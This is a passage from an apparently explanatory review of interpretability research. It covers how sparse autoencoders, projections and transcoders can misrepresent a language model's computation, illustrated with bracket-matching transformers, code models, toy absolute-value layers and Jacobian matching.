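The reported error therefore needs to be multiplied by 1/(1 − w). For Qwen-2.5-7B, U is 0.00037 and 1 − w is 0.00112, so about 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction is unexplained. The formula agreed with direct measurements to within 0.2% in all nine models for which Delisle and Tan checked it. Four of them are:

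| Model | Share of the dominant direction | Explained variance | Unexplained outside that direction | 1/(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 893 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest explained variance of the four models but the worst fit outside the dominant direction. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest explained variance but the second-best fit outside that direction.

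The hidden error affects the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoders with the dominant direction removed from the activations and added it back afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained variance outside the direction fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, while the overall score rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. Substituting the original autoencoder's vectors into the model raised its prediction error by 0.115, while substituting the retrained one's raised it by 0.065, 44% less.

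Many published autoencoders avoid most of this problem because their developers rescale the activations first. For one GPT-2 autoencoder, the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall error before rescaling and 1.03 times after. Leaving out the first token of each text also works for some models. It reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share is still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

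A dominant direction may also explain a result in *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026). Salfati kept only the eight highest-variance directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, which held about 95% of the variance. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity was still 145 when he kept 256 of the 768 directions, which held about 99.9% of the variance.

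A score corrected for one direction still weights the remaining features by their variance, so they do not count equally. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

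### Whether the inequality means anything

One reply is that unequal variance may reflect real differences in how a network computes its features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines when this is so in two-layer linear networks. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ turns h into Qh but leaves every output unchanged. If Q stretches one direction tenfold, the variance along that direction rises a hundredfold. In one of the paper's examples, the hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant while the network still performs its task perfectly.

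Most of this freedom disappears if the network also has to tolerate random noise in its weights. Noise in the second layer does more damage when the hidden vectors are long, and noise in the first layer does more damage when the second layer's weights are large. At the best compromise, the training data alone determine the similarities between the hidden vectors. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its inputs or to generalise well does not have this effect. Braun and colleagues conclude that similar representations can reflect a shared computational advantage as well as a shared function.

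This is a good reason not to dismiss patterns of variance as accidents, but it doesn't explain the gap between the easy and hard features. In the linear theory, two independent outputs of equal size get equal variance under the best compromise. The experiments on training order also show that a network's history can change the variances even when its outputs stay the same.

Lampinen and colleagues accept that the inequality comes from real differences between the features and has real effects. In the 2024 experiments, for example, the researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Explained variance can therefore indicate what a later system will learn to use, even though it is a poor measure of what the network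 itself uses. Lampinen and colleagues use "bias" mainly to mean the mistaken conclusions people draw from such measures.

They also argue that analysing representations is worthwhile because the high-variance features control part of the output. Ignoring variance would not help. The simple network has only two outputs, so at most two of the 64 dimensions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers. A method that treated all 64 alike would mostly describe irrelevant ones.

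Causal tests can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose which features to test by looking at regressions or principal components, so they may never test the hard one. A strong edit to one feature can also override the others, making that feature look like the only cause. Interventions on a surrogate's parts have a further weakness. Delisle and Tan switched off their autoencoders' features one at a time, and in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start. These features jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and their other components cancel out. When one is removed, the remaining components no longer cancel, so much of the damage comes from the way the autoencoder happened to divide up the vector.

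Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what the system does and looking for the representations behind each behaviour. For the simple network, this would immediately expose the missing feature. If a surrogate built on the easy feature replaced the last hidden layer, the network would still get every easy answer right but would get half the hard ones wrong. A brain or a language model, however, does too many things for anyone to list.

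## Simplified models that fail on new kinds of input

A feature with little variance may not affect a model's output until the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified the internal vectors of small transformers. The simplified models closely matched the originals on familiar kinds of input but often diverged from them on new kinds, even when the originals still gave the right answer.

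### Matching brackets

Their main networks learned to continue strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The networks have two layers, which seem to divide the work:

1. The first layer calculates the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.
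2. The second layer finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

In `([]`, for example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so a closing bracket that comes next must be round.

The second layer uses attention for this search. Each position has two 32-dimensional vectors, a query and a key, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

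- Projection keeps only the parts of the keys and queries that lie along a few dominant directions.
- Clustering replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small set of averages.
- One-hot attention leaves the vectors alone but puts all the attention on the best match.

The directions and averages are computed from 1,000 training strings, whereas one-hot attention needs no data. Only projection is linear, because it rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions. However, those directions come from the network's own activations rather than from auxiliary variables.

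| Test strings | Full model's accuracy | Agreement after projection or clustering | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar order of opening and closing, different bracket types | 100% | High | High |
| New order of opening and closing | Nearly 100% | Lower | High |
| Greater depth than in training | About 75% | Lower | Lower |

On the familiar orders, a projection onto only four dimensions gave nearly the same predictions as the full model. On new orders, it often differed from the full model, which was almost always right. The familiar strings were much shorter than the new ones, with at most 30 brackets, so length could have caused the difference. But the simplified models also attended to the wrong brackets in a separate test set of new orders with at most 32 brackets.

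When a simplified model attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually an even number of positions from the right one. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so positions an even distance apart have depths that are both odd or both even. The simplified vectors had kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the information about exact depth. On easy strings, that distinction may be enough to find the right bracket.

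On strings with brackets nested 11 or 12 deep, an eight-dimensional projection failed in some cases that the full model got right. At shallower depths, both models tended to pick brackets two levels too high or too low. The projection could therefore explain some of the network's mistakes at familiar depths, but not its behaviour at new ones.

### When the simplified model does better

With one-hot attention, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. The original often attended most to the correct bracket but gave too much attention to others. Suppose it puts 40% of its attention on the correct round bracket and 30% on each of two square ones. If the brackets' influence is proportional to their attention, the square brackets outweigh the round one by 60% to 40%, and the network outputs the wrong type. One-hot attention puts all the weight on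 the round bracket, so the simplified model outputs the correct type.

The simplification removed the cause of the network's mistake, so anyone who used the simplified model to predict how deeply nested a string the network can handle would be too optimistic. The ideal words for CLIP and the full-stop vectors for language models were also sometimes more accurate than the originals, but here the extra accuracy hides the network's weakness on deeply nested strings. One-hot attention had matched the network on new orders, so matching it on one kind of new input did not guarantee matching it on another.

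### Code and commands

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. These networks have four layers, each with four attention heads that search separately. The researchers trained them on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then simplified one head at a time. On characters that the full model predicted correctly, the simplified versions matched it consistently more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

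The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. One attention head seemed to copy repeated names by finding an earlier occurrence and attending to what followed it. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap. In human-written code, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so a network may not need to track depth precisely.

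One test on SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions, also showed no gap. The network had seen "jump" only as a one-word command and had to use it in longer commands. Earlier work found that networks that succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions calculated from the training data should still work. With the withheld letter-position pairs, the surrogate had likewise seen both parts separately. A small gap reappeared on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training.

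### Directions that rotate

One possible cause of these gaps is that new inputs use directions that barely appear in the data used to build the simplified model. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate how much variance this can lose in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. In the simplest case, the activations vary along a single direction, which turns by an angle θ for new inputs. Projecting onto the old direction then loses a fraction sin²θ of the variance, or 25% for a 30° turn, even if the projection was perfect on the original inputs.

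One repair has been tested on sparse autoencoders and on transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with sparsely active units. It keeps the units' activations but rotates their output directions towards those that the new inputs use, then refits the directions by ridge regression. It needs about 2,000 activation vectors from the new inputs. On prompts designed to provoke false answers, substituting a transcoder into GPT-2 changed the model's prediction error by 0.0473 before the repair and 0.0014 after it. For a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, the change fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

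Rotation alone made the GPT-2 transcoder worse on a causal test, which removes the units the surrogate ranks highest and measures how far the model's score for its answer falls. The normalised drop shrank from 0.74 to 0.44, even though the directions now lined up perfectly. Adding the refit raised it to 0.96. So a surrogate can cover the right space and still divide it up badly. The repair also requires examples of the new inputs, so it can't reveal failures on a kind of input that nobody has collected.

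Friedman and colleagues also suggest that a simplified model may fail because the projection drops a feature that is present in the original data but has very little variance, as happened with the hard feature in the previous section. More data would not necessarily fix this. The researchers tested only small networks and simplified one component at a time, so they could not measure how such errors add up across a large model.

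### Different rules behind the same answers

Two full networks can also give the same answers on every familiar input while following different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings of round brackets were valid. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed just by counting brackets.

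All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. Some networks accepted these strings and others rejected them. A third group accepted any of these that began with an opening bracket, a rule that would have failed on half of the invalid training strings. A surrogate that only counts brackets would match almost every answer from all three groups on familiar strings.

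Li and colleagues found that attention patterns on familiar strings could predict which networks would apply the nesting rule to new strings. Many of those networks had heads that tracked where a string broke the rule. But switching heads off showed that some types of head suppressed the rule instead of supporting it. A description can therefore predict behaviour on new inputs and still be wrong about the mechanism.

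The effects of switching off attention heads on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with the effects on new strings, so interventions need testing on new inputs too. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that many different attention patterns allow near-optimal performance on bracket languages, which is a reason for caution about attention patterns in general.

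### A special unit for one input

Projection and clustering fail by leaving something out, but a surrogate can also contain a mechanism that the target model lacks. Olah's absolute-value example, mentioned at the start, shows how this can happen in a transcoder. Olah describes the note containing the example as very preliminary, like a colleague's early thoughts at a lab meeting. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had earlier trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and used them to trace a computation in GPT-2 small.

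The original layer turns each entry xᵢ of its input into its absolute value, ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). In the training data, each entry is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. The exception is one repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), for which the transcoder learns a special unit. This unit adds

ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)·p

to the output, where λ and b are constants. Suppose that λ = 5 and b = 14. Since p·p = 3, the unit computes ReLU(15 − 14) = 1 for the repeated input and outputs p, which is the right answer. The table gives the first three entries for inputs near p.

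| Input | Original layer | Special unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.99, 1, 1) | (0.99, 1, 1) | (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder's ordinary units still handle most other inputs. But the weights of the three units that would otherwise respond to p have changed so that those units don't activate when p appears.

Training favours the special unit because it penalises the transcoder for having many active units. The ordinary solution needs three active units for p, and the special one needs only one. If repeated copies of p make up a share r of the data and each active unit adds s to the penalty, the special unit lowers the average penalty by 2rs. This fits Olah's experiments, which varied both r and s and found that their product determines whether special units form. Such a unit would be faithful if the original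 layer had also memorised p, but this layer treats p like any other input.

### Matching the slopes

The special unit gives the right output at p but the wrong response to small changes. In the original layer, changing the first entry of the input affects only the first entry of the output. In the special unit, it changes all three by five times as much. The Jacobians, which list these responses, differ at p even though the outputs are equal. For the first three entries, they are

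original: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

special unit: (5, 5, 5), (5, 5, 5), (5, 5, 5)

and their squared differences add up to 198. Jacobian matching adds this sum to the training penalty. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian has almost 590,000 entries, so calculating them all for every input would be very expensive. Instead, one can multiply both Jacobians by a random vector v and penalise

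‖J_original v − J_transcoder v‖²

which is proportional to the full sum on average and much cheaper to compute.

In the toy problem, this removed the special unit, although the ordinary units for the first three entries remained slightly distorted. One weakness Olah describes is that a transcoder could get around the method by adding units with large weights and very negative constants. These units would be barely active, so they would add little to a penalty based on the size of activations, but they would still change the Jacobian. A penalty closer to a plain count of active units discourages this.

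The other weakness is that a perfect match may not be desirable. If a real layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one strong response for the active feature and perhaps nine weak ones for the others. A good explanation should leave out the weak ones, so it's unclear how closely the Jacobians should match.

### What carries over to linear surrogates

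Olah's surrogate is sparse and nonlinear. A linear surrogate could not learn the special unit, because the unit needs a threshold to stay inactive on inputs that only partly resemble p, and a weighted sum has no threshold. A linear surrogate could memorise p only if the researcher supplied a variable that equals 1 for p and 0 for all other inputs.

Fitting optimizes a surrogate's outputs on the data, regardless of how the surrogate computes them. Suppose someone fits a straight line to the absolute value function using only positive numbers. The fit is ŷ = x, with an R² of 1 on the original data and on any held-out positive numbers. The slope is also exactly right, so Jacobian matching on those data would not reveal an error. But the surrogate is wrong for every negative number. For an input of −0.5, it gives −0.5 instead of 0.5.

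### One step at a time

Replacing a network layer by layer allows fewer alternative mechanisms than replacing it all at once, because each transcoder has to reproduce the real output of its layer using a single round of nonlinear units. Olah compares this to two sorting programs, which probably use the same algorithm if their memory contents match after every step. But the absolute-value layer is a single step, and its transcoder still used a different mechanism to compute the output.

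A surrogate can more easily match a network's outputs without matching its computation when it can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of +1 or −1. The first layer computes the two XORs, using units such as ReLU(a − b − 1), and the second combines them. Training a separate transcoder for each layer recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder, whose first-layer units can write directly to later layers, used no second-layer units. It learned a lookup table with eight first-layer units that reproduced the output perfectly on all 16 possible inputs.

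The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. One common version of the penalty depends on the combined length of all of a unit's outputs. If one unit writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2, but if four separate units each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 4. A lookup table is unusually easy to build for only 16 inputs, so the toy network may exaggerate the problem.

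Evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows the correct circuit. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2, separate transcoders had units that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and help the model continue a software licence. Editing these units changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no equivalent units in the cross-layer transcoder, so there the prediction looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be correct in this case.

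### Jacobians in larger models

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the real layers in an 18-layer language model. The similarity seemed to fall as the transcoders got larger. In related work, transcoders broke addition into many separate facts, with a unit for sums that end in 5, such as 6 + 9. Other research, however, suggests that language models use a more general geometric method.

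Lindsey and colleagues instead propose replacing each layer with a set of linear maps, each active only for certain inputs. At the same level of sparsity, the Jacobians of this replacement were substantially closer to the original layer's than a transcoder's were. One reason is that a transcoder with 50 active units can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, whereas a single linear map can respond to many more. These results are also preliminary.

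Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron in the real layer. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other units together gave about 0.05.

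A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret, since a sparse surrogate cannot match the whole Jacobian and perhaps shouldn't. The difference between neuron features and the other units is more informative. The other units also varied more between training runs. When the researchers trained a million-unit transcoder twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 units had a close match in the other run, and roughly half of those were neuron features.

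Researchers also compared transcoders with a simpler surrogate that keeps only the layer's most active neurons and applies a trained linear correction to the output. This surrogate explained much less of the variance than the transcoders, but substituting it changed the model's predictions less. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler surrogate, because the researchers trained its correction partly to preserve those predictions.

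The remaining units may still be meaningful. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder unit chosen for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts separately. The units may describe the text well without corresponding to any step in the layer's computation.
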